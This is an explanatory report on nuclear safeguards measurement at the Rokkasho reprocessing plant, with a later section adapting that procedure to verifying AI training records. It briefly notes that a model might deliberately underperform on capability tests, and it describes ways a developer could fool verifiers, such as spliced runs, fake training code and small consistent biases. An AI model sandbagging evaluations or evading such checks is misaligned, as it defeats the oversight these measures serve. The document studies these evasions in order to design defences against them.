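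They give no figures for these costs, but one system shows how large the costs could be. The inspectors originally planned to share the operator's instrument for measuring plutonium in waste drums, but they could not justify the cost of authenticating it. Instead they use a standard type of IAEA gamma detector, which takes about 15 minutes per drum and should detect less than a gram of plutonium.

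Elsewhere at the plant, the two inspectorates share nearly all their equipment. Of the 19 safeguards systems the review describes, at least 17 serve both inspectorates, and five of those also serve the operator. Only the equipment for checking bottles of uranium powder is marked as not shared. The inspectors have kept some independence from the operator where it matters most. They have their own pressure gauges for the 12 most important tanks, connected directly to the tanks' measuring lines, while for 80 less important tanks they take a copy of the signal from the operator's gauges. For the waste left after dissolving the fuel, they installed their own neutron counters in much the same place as the operator's but chose a different physical method, so a fault in the operator's method would be unlikely to affect theirs.

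Ehinger and Johnson conclude that the operator, the state and the IAEA should each have their own measuring equipment wherever possible, and that it might have been cheaper for the IAEA to own its equipment from the start. A year later they wrote more mildly that separate ownership "may be a better choice when possible". They accept that a lack of space will always force some sharing.

This advice is about measuring and monitoring systems and applies only partly to a laboratory. A second pressure gauge is a small box on a pipe, but a second laboratory would need its own hot cells, glove boxes, drains, ventilation and branch of the sampling network, inside a plant whose designers had trouble finding room for one. The two reviewers don't call for separate laboratories. It would be more practical for the IAEA to own certain items in the shared rooms, such as a mass spectrometer, a balance and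 a stock of certified spike, and to keep them locked when its analysts are away. Nobody has published who owns which instrument at Rokkasho.

### Why they share anyway

Money is one reason. Johnson and Ehinger think the IAEA cannot afford the cost of safeguards at a large plant, and Ehinger and Johnson expect the operator to pay the largest share. The IAEA's advertisement gives a starting salary of $64,121 a year plus $36,805 for the cost of living in Tokyo. Replacing NMCC's 18 analysts with IAEA staff at that rate would cost about $1.8 million a year, not counting pensions, housing, travel or equipment.

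Japan would also have to analyse samples even if the IAEA had its own laboratory. The safeguards agreement obliges the government to run its own nuclear accounting and control system, and state inspectors carry out much the same checks as the IAEA's. According to Naito, three reprocessing facilities took up 1,434 of the 2,763 person-days that the state spent on inspections in 2008, and NMCC provided 1,360 of them. Two laboratories would both need samples from the same tanks, and the sampling network already has difficulty supplying one.

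Local staff offer continuity as well. In 1999 Japan's parliament allowed the government to delegate inspections to a specialist body. The Nuclear Material Control Center (NMCC) explains in a brochure from about 2008 that the state needed more expertise and a stable inspection staff. By contrast, the IAEA's professional staff normally leave after seven years, and the project that prepared safeguards at Rokkasho had five heads between 1991 and 2006. NMCC analysts who have spent a career with the same hot cells will know their quirks better than a newcomer from Vienna.

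That experience also makes the people who have it the best placed to misuse the equipment, and an IAEA analyst who relies on them to explain an odd reading is not fully independent. Rotation probably makes the IAEA's staff less skilled on average, but also less likely to grow too close to their hosts. The IAEA has influenced NMCC too. NMCC told its regulator that it was reorganising its analytical work partly because the IAEA wanted higher-quality analyses. An inspectorate with no access to the state's laboratory would have found it harder to ask for that.

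The people involved regard the collaboration as a success. Johnson, Iwamoto and colleagues (2016), in *Collaboration Between the IAEA, Japan State Authorities, and JNFL*, credit it with making an agreed safeguards system possible. The four came from a consultancy, JNFL, the IAEA and NMCC, so every party to the arrangement contributed to this favourable assessment. Shirley Johnson had also criticised the cost of shared equipment, but the two opinions are compatible because sharing can be good for cooperation and still be an expensive way to get trustworthy measurements.

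The IAEA has chosen to share equipment again at J-MOX, the fuel factory under construction next to the reprocessing plant. Chew, Nakajima and colleagues describe a plan for many shared unattended systems, with the IAEA, JSGO or JNFL owning and maintaining each one. The IAEA began the J-MOX project in 2005, before Ehinger and Johnson published their advice, so the choice to share is not evidence that the agency considered separate ownership and rejected it.

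## Checking the results, and what happens when the laboratory is unavailable

Once JNFL has declared the plutonium in a tank and the OSL has measured its own sample, the inspectors have two figures that will almost never agree exactly. They have to judge whether ordinary measurement error explains the difference. *Nuclear material accountancy and data verification (the muf-d-problem)* describes the agreed arrangement as two tests. Inspectors first compare the operator's data with their own. If the differences are not significant, they use the operator's data to draw up the material balance, then test that balance for missing material. The accounts therefore normally rest on JNFL's figures, which inspectors check against the OSL's results.

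### One pair of results

Burr, Krieger and colleagues (2016), in *The impact of metrology study sample size on uncertainty in IAEA safeguards*, set out the test for a single item. Inspectors calculate the relative difference

d = (operator's value − inspectors' value) ÷ operator's value

and compare it with about three times the combined uncertainty of the two measurements:

combined uncertainty = √(operator's uncertainty² + inspectors' uncertainty²)

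Each uncertainty includes both random and systematic error. Taking the square root of the sum of their squares gives a smaller total than adding the uncertainties directly, because two independent errors are unlikely to both be at their largest and in opposite directions.

Burr and colleagues at the IAEA write the test for an item that contains less than the operator declared, such as a can of powder from which someone has taken a little. At the start of a reprocessing plant, inspectors must also check for more plutonium than declared, because a thief there would understate the amount coming in. The example below therefore ignores the sign of the difference between the declared and measured amounts.

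Suppose JNFL declares 2.000 g of plutonium per litre of dissolved fuel and the inspectors find 2.030 g, a difference of 1.5%. Suppose also that JNFL measured by IDMS, with an uncertainty exactly at the 0.28% target. The calculation leaves out the errors from taking the two samples.

| Inspectors' method | Inspectors' uncertainty | Combined uncertainty | Threshold | A 1.5% difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
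| HKED | 0.94% | 0.98% | 2.9% | Accepted |
| IDMS, undiluted sample | 0.28% | 0.40% | 1.2% | Investigated |

The same two results are accepted with one method and rejected with the other. Acceptance means only that measurement error could have produced the difference, and a 1.5% difference in an 80 kg batch is 1.2 kg of plutonium.

The threshold also has to keep false alarms rare. If errors follow a normal distribution, a difference caused only by measurement error exceeds three standard deviations, in either direction, about once in 370 comparisons. At 350 samples a year, that is roughly one false alarm a year, which inspectors have time to investigate. A threshold of two standard deviations would give about 16 a year.

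### Small differences in the same direction

A patient thief would keep every difference under the threshold, so inspectors also add the differences up. They use the D statistic ("D" for difference):

D = number of batches × average difference per measured batch

Random errors partly cancel when results are averaged, but a consistent falsification does not. The next table covers ten batches of 80 kg, about 20 days of operation at full capacity, with both sides using IDMS. The threshold is 1.2% (nearly 1 kg) for a single batch and 7.1 kg for D.

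| Observed differences (invented) | D | Single-batch test | D test |
|---|---|---|---|
| JNFL's figure is 2.5% low for one batch, the rest agree | 2 kg | Alarm | No alarm |
| JNFL's figures are 1% low for all ten batches | 8 kg | No alarm | Alarm |
| Five figures are 1% low and five are 1% high | 0 kg | No alarm | No alarm |

The single large difference involves a quarter of a significant quantity and often has an ordinary explanation, such as a weighing mistake. The ten small ones add up to a whole significant quantity, and chance alone would rarely produce them. Real results would be less tidy. If someone stole 1% of each batch, random errors would push some of the individual differences past 1.2%, and the inspectors might get their first warning from one of those.

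*The effectiveness of sampling plans based on both item-by-item tests and the stratum D-statistic* (Krieger, Bevill and colleagues, 2023) says that the combined statistic is better at detecting slight falsifications, which the IAEA calls bias defects. The IAEA currently decides how many samples to take as if it would only test items one by one. The paper examines whether using both tests would allow fewer samples for the same chance of detection, which matters at a plant where the sampling network is a bottleneck. In the example above, measuring five of the ten batches would raise the threshold for D only from 7.1 to 7.4 kg, but it would leave five batches unchecked, so a single large falsification would have an even chance of going undetected.

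The threshold barely moves because most of it comes from systematic error. For the simple case in which every item contains about the same amount, Burr and colleagues give

variance of D = N² × (random variance ÷ n + systematic variance)

where N is the number of batches and n the number that the inspectors measured, which affects only the random term. Over a full year of 100 batches, the threshold would be about 68 kg if the systematic errors never changed, so inspectors could not detect 8 kg taken evenly over the year in this way. With HKED in place of IDMS, even the ten-batch threshold would be about 14 kg, and the theft in the table's second row would pass.

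Thieves could also split the theft between the two tests. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) distinguishes "diversion into D", where the records are false, from "diversion into MUF" (material unaccounted for), where the records are true and the thief hopes that measurement error will hide the loss. Somebody who took 8 kg might hide 5 kg with false declarations and leave 3 kg as an apparent measurement error. To counter this, the IAEA also calculates a balance from the inspectors' own measurements, in which the full 8 kg would be missing. But that balance uses the operator's figures for parts of the plant that the inspectors have not measured.

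### Following up a difference

According to the glossary, a significant difference between operator and inspector is an indicator of possible diversion and requires further investigation. There seems to be no published procedure for Rokkasho, but the available equipment suggests an order, starting with the cheapest checks:

1. Inspectors go back over the weights, dilutions and typed entries, and the ASAS record of the jug's journey.
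2. They measure a solution of known concentration on the same instrument.
3. They analyse the rest of the sample again, using IDMS if the first result came from the X-ray instrument.
4. They compare the result with the tank's density readings and with data from neighbouring tanks.
5. They ask JNFL for the raw data behind its declaration and for any of its own sample that remains.
6. They take a fresh sample, if the solution is still in the tank.

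The last step will often be impossible, because at full capacity a new batch would arrive about every two days and the solution may be gone before a slow IDMS analysis is finished. Ehinger and Johnson want the inspectors' software to flag discrepancies automatically and to let inspectors open the detailed data behind each summary, which would save some time.

Most alarms will probably turn out to be mistakes, but according to the glossary, discarding outliers without a clear explanation can make the measurements look less variable than they are.

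### Testing the inspectors' laboratory

A run of differences in one direction may just as well come from a miscalibrated instrument in the OSL. To tell the two apart, inspectors need evidence about their own errors that does not depend on JNFL.

Since 2008 the OSL has taken part in more proficiency tests and comparisons with other laboratories, both in Japan and abroad. In a typical proficiency test, an organiser sends out samples and compares each laboratory's answer with a reference value. In *Continuous Analytical Performances Monitoring at the On Site Laboratory*, Duhamel, Decaillon and colleagues (2014) describe how the staff scheduled the tests to cover most of the OSL's methods. The staff evaluated the results by analysis of variance, which separates the scatter within groups of measurements from the scatter between groups. The paper discusses the results in terms of random, systematic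 and long-term systematic error. Its abstract gives no figures for the OSL's errors, so the figures below are invented.

Suppose the laboratory measures a certified solution three times in each of four rounds, recalibrating before each round. The table shows how far each result is from the certified value, in per cent.

| Round | Results | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.3, +0.1, +0.2 | +0.2 |
| 2 | −0.1, 0.0, −0.2 | −0.1 |
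| 3 | +0.4, +0.3, +0.5 | +0.4 |
| 4 | 0.0, +0.2, +0.1 | +0.1 |

- Within each round the results scatter with a standard deviation of 0.1%, which is the random error.
- The four averages have a variance of 0.043. Random error would account for 0.1² ÷ 3, or 0.003, which leaves 0.04. Its square root, 0.2%, is the short-term systematic error, which changes with each calibration.
- The average of all the results is +0.15%, which is the best estimate of the long-term error. Its own uncertainty is about 0.1%, so the laboratory couldn't yet say whether it reads high.

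Measuring the solution 20 times in one round would hardly help, because all 20 results would share one calibration. Halving the uncertainty of the long-term error would take 16 rounds instead of four. A laboratory therefore needs a programme that runs for years, and the OSL's had run for about six when Duhamel and colleagues described it. The contributors include staff of the IAEA, JSGO and NMCC, so the people who run the laboratory also evaluated it. An outside organiser's reference values would still be hard to dispute.

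NMCC lists a "three-comparison of DA analysis" among its forms of cooperation with the IAEA. DA stands for destructive analysis, the chemical analysis of samples, and the three parties are presumably JNFL, NMCC and the IAEA. A third laboratory helps attribute errors, because the differences between two laboratories' results show the size of their combined error but not how much each contributed. Burr and colleagues found that using paired results to divide the error between operator and inspector works poorly unless the measured items are nearly identical.

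With three laboratories the division is simple. Suppose the differences between JNFL and the IAEA scatter by 0.5%, those between JNFL and NMCC also by 0.5%, and those between the IAEA and NMCC by 0.4%. Then

JNFL's variance = (0.5² + 0.5² − 0.4²) ÷ 2 = 0.17

JNFL's own error is the square root of this, about 0.41%, and the same method gives 0.28% for each inspectorate. The calculation assumes the three errors are independent. If the IAEA and NMCC used the same instrument in the OSL, the formula would count any error they shared as part of JNFL's.

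The most independent check available would be to occasionally send part of a sample to Seibersdorf. Delay would not matter for a control sample, and sending a few a year would mean little paperwork. The two laboratories have measured the same synthetic mixtures when developing methods, but there is no public information on whether inspectors routinely send control samples from Rokkasho.

The inspectors' thresholds depend on this work because the IAEA bases them on "performance values", which are error estimates drawn from past differences between paired measurements. The IAEA also draws the International Target Values from past differences, but it calculates performance values separately for each facility and method. Burr and colleagues simulated how the number of past pairs affects the calculation of how many items to check. The typical error was about 13 items with four pairs, 8 with 15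 pairs and about 6 with 500 pairs, which they consider unrealistically many. Rokkasho has some history from its test runs but none from commercial operation, so its first thresholds may need revising.

### Reviewing the operator's laboratory

Inspectors also have a stake in how well JNFL measures, because JNFL's uncertainty is part of the threshold, and an operator with something to hide could benefit from larger measurement errors. If JNFL's errors were twice the target value, the threshold in the IDMS example would rise from 1.2% to 1.9%, and the 1.5% difference would pass without investigation.

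JNFL, the IAEA and the Japanese authorities have carried out several joint technical reviews of JNFL's laboratory since 2012. According to *Technical Review of Operator's Destructive Analyses at the Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant*, the reviewers had to establish whether JNFL had kept its earlier promises to improve its analyses. They assessed its quality system by reading documents and watching staff demonstrate the work, and its measured performance by using the laboratory's own results or comparisons with other laboratories. Specialists from every organisation also discussed problems and possible solutions with the laboratory's staff. JNFL's methods had to be reliable and meet the latest International Target Values.

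The reviews recommended ways to strengthen JNFL's improvement plan. The recommendations do not seem to be public, nor does any account of which ones JNFL carried out. A JNFL employee presented the work, with co-authors from the IAEA, the regulator and NMCC, so it is unlikely to dwell on failures.

Four people, three from the IAEA and one from NMCC, contributed both to this paper and to the OSL study. That probably made the reviews better, since these specialists knew from their own laboratory what can go wrong. But if JNFL adopted the inspectors' procedures and reference materials, the two laboratories would agree more closely partly because they shared errors, and the difference test would look more reassuring than it should. Reviewers can avoid this by holding JNFL to a standard of accuracy and letting it choose its own spikes and calibration solutions.

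### When the OSL is out of action

Some failures, unlike a fire, affect only one instrument. If the HKED broke down, the combination of gamma and mass spectrometry described earlier could speed up the work on plutonium products, but not on dissolved fuel.

In March 2021 a fire broke out in an OSL glove box for low-radioactivity material. On 2 April JSGO asked JNFL to help deal with the consequences for safeguards, according to JNFL (2022), in *六ヶ所保障措置分析所バックアッププラン確立に係る許認可上の取扱いについて* ("Licensing treatment of establishing a back-up plan for the Rokkasho safeguards analytical laboratory"). With the IAEA's agreement, JSGO set up a task force of the IAEA, JSGO, NMCC and JNFL to plan for any similar event. The length of the interruption to the OSL's work does not appear to be public.

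Shipping the samples abroad was unattractive because of the number of samples and the preparation involved, as JNFL has explained. The parties instead agreed to use JNFL's own laboratory when inspectors cannot receive or analyse samples at the OSL during an inspection. The IAEA and JSGO would put this plan into effect and monitor the arrival of the samples and every analysis.

Kikuchi and colleagues explain that this is difficult because JNFL designed its laboratory for controlling the process and keeping its accounts, not for safeguards. They list authenticating samples and analytical procedures among the challenges. Inspectors could still track the sample jugs through the pneumatic network, because their detectors already register when one goes to JNFL's laboratory. After that, the sample would be in rooms that the inspected company controls, so inspectors would have to watch it from arrival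 until the result was recorded, much as they once did at Tokai.

The procedures are harder to authenticate. JNFL's staff would handle the vials, and any fault in the company's balances, spikes or calibration constants would affect both the declaration and the inspectors' check. The staff would also see the inspectors' results as they appeared, so the rule that the company declares first would be essential.

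The task force has been working out how to authenticate the samples to the IAEA's satisfaction and which methods to use. In 2022, JNFL also asked whether its licence allowed it to receive standard samples from the IAEA and carry out the analyses. The IAEA would presumably use the standards to test JNFL's instruments on solutions whose true values only the IAEA knows. If somebody lowered every result by 1% to match a false declaration, four standards mixed in with the real samples would also come out about 1% low. If the laboratory met the IDMS target values, the average of the four would be uncertain by only 0.22%, so the inspectors would notice.

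Disguised standards can test the laboratory only if its staff cannot recognise them. Anyone with a radiation monitor could tell dissolved spent fuel from a solution mixed from purified uranium and plutonium. JNFL also knows roughly what concentration to expect from its own tanks. For dissolved fuel, the inspectors would need either standards made from real spent fuel, which are difficult to prepare and ship, or someone watching every step. Disguising standards as plutonium nitrate would be easier.

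The fallback's location is another weakness. According to JNFL's 2022 paper, both the OSL and the replacement laboratory are in the plant's analysis building. A fire confined to one glove box would leave JNFL's laboratory usable, but a strong earthquake or a loss of the building's ventilation might close both. NMCC's emergency drill in November 2025 assumed that an earthquake had damaged a glove box's exhaust filter and released radioactive material outside the facility. NMCC's report on the drill lists eight parts of the main exercise, including cooperation with JNFL and with the regulator's emergency centre. None involved moving the inspectors' analyses elsewhere, though a nuclear accident drill would not necessarily cover that.

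JNFL's staff presented the back-up work at a conference in 2023. No public document seems to confirm that the task force has finished, or that anyone has tried the procedure on real samples. The delay has mattered little so far because the plant has not started commercial operation. With the plant at full capacity, a ten-day closure of the laboratory without a substitute would let about 400 kg of plutonium through with no independent measurement of its concentration. Inspectors would still have the tank levels and the cameras, and could ship a few samples from the most important tanks to Austria and wait for the results. JNFL could also stop feeding fuel into the plant, but the published descriptions of the plan do not say who would decide that.

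## Using the same procedure on AI models and training records

The work at Rokkasho follows a fixed order, from the operator's declaration through sampling and custody to measurement and comparison. Very little of this depends on plutonium, so inspectors could follow the same order to check a claim about an AI system whose owner won't let it leave the building.

Several proposals for AI agreements use the IAEA as a model. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), for example, describes the agency's inspections, cameras, environmental sampling, satellite images and material accounting, and suggests a similar mix for data centres. That list omits the Rokkasho laboratory, and no published proposal for AI seems to discuss it, so the step-by-step comparison that follows is new.

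The individual steps come from published work, mainly two long surveys. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) lists dozens of possible measures and estimates how feasible each is. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) covers the technical design in more depth, drawing partly on 18 interviews with experts. It is a working paper from RAND, an American research organisation, and had not been through peer review. Both surveys assume that the cheating party could be a well-resourced state working with its own companies.

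### What inspectors would have to examine

Baker and colleagues give an example of a rule that states might adopt, which would require developers to test powerful new models for their usefulness in making weapons of mass destruction and to deal with any unmanageable risk before releasing them widely. Inspectors checking compliance need to know which model the developer tested, how the developer made it, and whether the public is using the same one. Finding this out could involve five kinds of material.

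| Item | What inspectors could learn | Why the holder would keep it in the building |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | What the model can do, and whether the tested model is the released one | Whoever copies them has the model |
| Training code and settings | Whether the developer trained the model as declared | Rivals could copy the methods |
| Training data | Whether it included prohibited material | Trade secrets, personal or classified information |
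| Logs of computation | Whether declared work accounts for the chips' time | They reveal projects and their scale |
| Records of use, meaning users' requests and the model's answers | Whether users got the declared model | Users' privacy, and promises to some customers to keep nothing |

States may be even more protective than companies. Scher and Thiergart think that in some futures a government would guard this information as closely as the location of its nuclear weapons. Commercial resistance also has a precedent. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), American drug companies lobbied in the 1990s against a verification protocol for the treaty banning biological weapons because they feared losing trade secrets.

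A nuclear sample contains almost nothing of value. The millilitre of dissolved fuel in the earlier example held 2 mg of plutonium, one four-millionth of a significant quantity. An AI developer can't provide a comparably small sample. To repeat part of the training, inspectors need the whole model as it was at that point, and a model from late in the run is nearly the finished product. The case for on-site analysis is therefore stronger for AI than for plutonium, but for a different reason. A file is quick and inexpensive to send, but the recipient can keep it.

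### Fixing the declaration before the choice of samples

A developer trains a model in many small steps. At each step, the training program feeds the model some data, calculates how to change the weights so that the model does better on that data, and changes them slightly. Every so often it saves a checkpoint, which contains the weights and whatever else the program needs to resume from that point. The training between two consecutive checkpoints is called a segment.

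The developer's declaration would be a record of the whole training run, which Scher and Thiergart call a training transcript. It would consist of the checkpoints, the training data in the order it was used, the code, the settings, and the random seeds (the starting values from which a computer generates its "random" numbers). It has to be complete enough for someone else to repeat any segment of the run.

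The developer then makes a cryptographic commitment to this record using a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string, often 32 bytes long. Anyone who has the file can compute the string, but nobody can work back from the string to the file or, in practice, find a different file that gives the same string. The developer can give the string to the inspectors without revealing anything about the model.

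One string can cover the whole training run. The developer hashes each of, say, 1,001 checkpoints, combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, and repeats this until a single string remains, known as a Merkle root. To prove later that a particular checkpoint was in the set, the developer needs to supply only that checkpoint and ten intermediate strings, which total about 320 bytes.

*OVIG* (2026), a recent protocol for checking training by an outside provider, uses this method. When training ends, the provider publishes a Merkle root for the final model and another for the states saved during training, and keeps the files. A committee then picks intervals at random and replays them. The provider has to reveal the states at both ends of each interval, and the committee checks them against the published roots. The training task is public, so the committee already knows which data the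 provider should have used at every step. An AI developer under inspection would want to keep its data secret, so the replay would have to happen somewhere sealed.

Commitments would remove a weakness of the sampling at Rokkasho, where JNFL knows in advance which vessels the inspectors have chosen. An AI developer can safely learn the inspectors' choice as soon as they make it, because a file altered after the commitment would no longer match its string. The inspectors can then draw conclusions about the segments they didn't choose, provided they choose at random and the developer couldn't predict the choice.

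A developer could still write a false record before committing to it. A longer delay between the computation and the commitment gives the developer more time to do this, so inspectors would want commitments throughout the run. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could also supply an unpredictable value that later results must depend on. The developer couldn't have computed those results before receiving the value.

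Records of how a model is used would disappear if nobody kept them, much as a batch of solution leaves its tank. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing them would add around 0.01% or less to the cost of running a large model, so the obstacle is privacy. They suggest, among other options, that the developer give the inspectors only hashes of the records. The inspectors would pick some of the hashes without seeing the records, and the developer would keep the matching records for later analysis and could delete the rest.

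### Moving the files into a sealed cluster

The OSL's counterpart is what Baker and colleagues call a trusted cluster, a small group of computers on which inspectors can analyse the developer's files without taking them away. The inspectors supply, guard and operate the machines. The developer controls the room, blocks any outside connection, and supervises the cluster's use.

Custody is much simpler for a file than for a plutonium sample, because inspectors don't need to track the file in transit as ASAS tracks a jug. The cluster computes the file's hash on arrival and compares it with the commitment. Changing a single digit would produce a different hash, so a match proves that the file is identical, whoever carried it and however long it took.

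The match doesn't prove that the file describes what happened on the developer's chips. A developer could keep a clean set of records alongside the real one and commit to the clean set. This is like drawing a properly tracked sample from the wrong tank, and inspectors would need evidence from the production machines to rule it out. Scher and Thiergart suggest that individual chips could occasionally save a digitally signed snapshot of their memory to compare with the declared checkpoints. Baker and colleagues suggest devices that record the data passing between servers. At around 100 gigabytes a second, each device would fill a one-terabyte disk in ten seconds, so it would have to keep only a random sample or process the data as it arrived.

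The inspectors could instead use the developer's own chips, which would be like borrowing JNFL's laboratory. Some AI chips already offer Confidential Computing, a feature that should let two parties run an agreed program on secret data and get a signed result without seeing each other's inputs. Baker and colleagues doubt that it would withstand an attack by a determined state. They report that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in comparable technologies from the chipmakers Intel and AMD in 2024 alone. Using a separate cluster avoids relying on the chips under inspection.

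Separation has its own difficulty, because the inspectors may need the same type of chip as the developer to reproduce its results. If the inspected state's own industry made that chip, it might contain a hidden function that recognises a test and returns the expected answer. Baker and colleagues suggest that the developer should also convert the code to run on hardware the inspectors trust, so that they can compare the results. Imitating the developer's chip in software would be safer still, but an expert they interviewed estimated the overhead at about 10,000 times, which limits this method to very small tests.

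### Running a segment again

For each segment that the inspectors choose, the work inside the cluster would go roughly like this:

1. The cluster loads the checkpoint from the start of the segment and checks its hash.
2. It loads the code, the seeds and the data that the record lists for that segment, and checks those hashes too.
3. It repeats the training steps up to the next checkpoint.
4. It compares the weights it has computed with the weights the developer declared.
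5. It reports only whether they agree.

Inspectors could check records of use in a similar way, by giving the declared model a recorded request and comparing its answer with the recorded one. They could also run their own tests on the declared weights, for instance to see whether the model helps with making weapons. Such tests are less reliable than re-execution. Scher and Thiergart point out that a developer might make the model perform badly on purpose, or the model might do so itself, and that evaluators may not know how to draw out everything a model can do.

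Re-execution is affordable because the inspectors don't have to repeat everything. Suppose that a run has 1,000 segments of equal size and that the developer has falsified 50 of them, or 5%, perhaps by training on prohibited data and declaring something harmless. The chance that one randomly chosen segment is honest is 95%. The chance that *n* choices are all honest is about 0.95ⁿ, and the inspectors want it to be no more than 5%:

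n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.95 = 58.4

So 59 segments give a 95% chance of catching at least one false one, for 5.9% of the original computation. (The formula allows the inspectors to draw the same segment twice. If they don't, 57 are enough.)

The number depends heavily on how much of the record is false. The next table gives exact figures for drawing without repeats.

| False segments out of 1,000 | Segments to re-run for a 95% chance of catching one | Share of the original computation |
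|---|---|---|
| 50 | 57 | 5.7% |
| 10 | 258 | 25.8% |
| 1 | 950 | 95% |

Random re-execution is therefore good at detecting widespread falsification but very unlikely to catch a single false segment. An inspectorate would have to decide in advance the smallest violation it needs to detect, as the IAEA did when it settled on 8 kg of plutonium.

Even 5.9% is a lot of computing. A hypothetical training run on 10,000 chips for 90 days uses 900,000 chip-days. Re-running 59 segments of it would take about 53,000 chip-days, or 53 days on a cluster of 1,000 chips. To finish in ten days, the inspectors would need more than 5,000 chips. If they worked alongside the run, with the developer committing to a portion of the record at a time, about 590 chips would keep pace.

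The cost is more manageable. At $2 per chip-hour, a rate Baker and colleagues use in one of their estimates, the run costs about $43 million and the re-execution $2.5 million. If each checkpoint takes up 12 terabytes, which is a guess for a model with a trillion weights, storing all 1,001 takes about 12,000 terabytes. That would add about $540,000 at the 2024 disk price in the same estimate.

### When an honest record doesn't match exactly

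Two computers can get different results from the same calculation, as two chemists can from the same vial. The main cause is rounding, because a computer keeps only a limited number of digits and the order in which it adds numbers can change the total. With three digits, 100 + 0.4 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 then gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. Thousands of chips working in parallel don't always add in the same order, and a small difference early in a segment affects everything that follows.

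For running a finished model, Baker and colleagues think that inspectors could get rid of such differences altogether. They list six causes and a remedy for each:

- The developer records the random seeds.
- Inspectors repeat whole batches of requests, because in some models the other requests in a batch affect how the model handles each one.
- The model calculates in whole numbers, for which the order of addition doesn't matter.
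- Numbers that grow too large "wrap around" instead of stopping at a maximum, which would make the order matter again.
- Both sides use the same rounding rules.
- Inspectors repeat a calculation if they suspect a hardware fault. The studies that Baker and colleagues cite found between one and 30 memory errors per billion hours of use.

With these in place, inspectors could demand an exact match, which no chemist can.

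Training is harder to reproduce exactly, but it can be done. Google DeepMind described the infrastructure it used to train the first Gemini models as fully deterministic. On most chips, however, calculating in a fixed order is slower. If inspectors accept small differences, they need a tolerance, like the threshold for the difference between JNFL's result and the OSL's. They might measure the distance between the recomputed and declared weights, divide it by the distance the weights moved during the training segment, and investigate if the ratio is too large.

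The tolerance has to allow for the number of comparisons. If an honest segment fails 1% of the time, a set of 59 has a 45% chance of at least one false alarm. To keep that chance to 5%, the failure rate must be about 0.09% per segment. But a looser tolerance lets more false segments through. If the test detects only 80% of them, the inspectors need 74 segments instead of 59 to be 95% sure of catching one.

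There is little experimental evidence on these error rates. Baker and colleagues cite training experiments from 2023 in which random hardware differences were small compared with the signs of a false record, but they say few experiments have tested the methods. *OVIG* is among the few attempts since then to build re-execution into a working protocol. Nobody seems to have published how often re-execution would wrongly fail an honest developer or pass a determined cheat on a training run as large as those of the leading AI companies. The IAEA has more than 30 years of paired results for nuclear measurements, but an AI inspectorate would have to start collecting its own.

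A developer could cheat by adding a small change, within the tolerance, to every segment. Suppose each honest segment moves the weights by one unit in a direction unrelated to the others, and the inspectors accept a difference of 0.01 units. After 1,000 segments, the honest movements would add up to about √1,000, or 32 units, because they partly cancel. A developer who added 0.01 units in the same direction every time would have shifted the model by 10 units, and every segment would have passed. Real training is less random than this and might undo some of the shift, but inspectors would still need a counterpart to the D statistic. They could check whether the discrepancies in their sampled segments tend to point the same way, since there is no obvious reason why harmless rounding would cause that.

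If a segment fails, following up is easier than at Rokkasho, because the developer's files are still available and the inspectors can rerun the segment on other machines. They could then follow the IAEA's practice. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), the agency first asks the state for clarification, may repeat its checks while the operator shuts down a process line, and can request access beyond what it normally has.

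### Records that pass and are still false

According to Baker and colleagues, inspectors must establish both that the declared computation leads to the declared result and that nobody could have produced the record without doing the computation. Re-execution tests the first directly, but a record that passes every re-run may still fail the second.

One trick is to join pieces of different training runs and declare them as a single run. Re-execution confirms each piece because only the joins are false. With a single join among 1,000 segments, a random sample of 57 has a 5.7% chance of including it. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend running tests that need little computation on every segment, instead of computationally heavy tests on a few. An abrupt jump in the weights would be one sign of a join.

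A developer could also submit a fake training program that overwrites the weights with values computed beforehand and hidden in the data. Re-running it would give exactly the declared result, so inspectors have to read the code, or use software that checks whether it has the structure of real training, to catch the deception.

Some of the strongest defences rely on randomness. If a verifiably random process chooses the starting weights, the developer can't pass off a partly trained model as the beginning of a new run. If a similar process sets the order of the data, the developer can't arrange examples to steer the model towards a result the developer already has. Inspectors can also test each checkpoint on the data that the record lists just before it. The checkpoint should do unusually well, because a model tends to retain its most recent training data best.

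A fixed data order doesn't suit every kind of training. In some reinforcement learning, a model produces its training data as it learns from its own attempts at a task, so nobody can shuffle the data in advance. Baker and colleagues suggest checking how the developer generated the data, but they have no complete solution. Scher and Thiergart accept that it may be impossible to prove that a given record is the only one that could have produced a given model.

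### Nothing to weigh

Nuclear inspectors can draw up a balance because plutonium that leaves a tank is no longer in it. But copying a model's weights leaves the original unchanged and its hash still matches, so no later measurement of the files will reveal the theft. The only protection is to stop copies from getting out, including any that an inspector might make.

The closest thing to a balance is an account of the chips' time, which Baker and colleagues call compute accounting:

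unexplained time = time the chips were available − time that verified work required

If the remainder is too small for a prohibited training run, the inspectors can be fairly confident that none took place there. Working out how much time the declared work needed is difficult, because chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a developer who declares a run of 10²⁵ operations when the chips actually performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. An honest developer whose chips repeated calculations would show the same gap as one who had used a third of the operations for something secret. If inspectors could account for the chips' time in the invented run to within 10%, the remainder would be 90,000 chip-days, equal to 1,000 chips working undetected throughout.

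Nobody has defined a significant quantity for computation, and any definition would go out of date. The mass of plutonium that a bomb needs doesn't fall each year, whereas Baker and colleagues note that developers need less and less computation to reach a given capability. An error that is acceptable when an agreement begins may later be large enough to hide a dangerous model.

Other checks can narrow the gap, with different weaknesses.

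- Power meters and similar sensors record how hard the chips are working. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that classifiers using such signals have identified AI training with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested them against a developer who disguises the work.
- Inspectors could limit the connections between groups of, for example, 128 chips. Each group could still answer users' requests, but the groups couldn't easily train a large model together. Scher and Thiergart like this option because it needs no access to code, although better methods of training over slow connections would weaken it.
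- *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway device that captures the traffic of a computing cluster, so that inspectors can check later for undeclared work. It is a schematic design.

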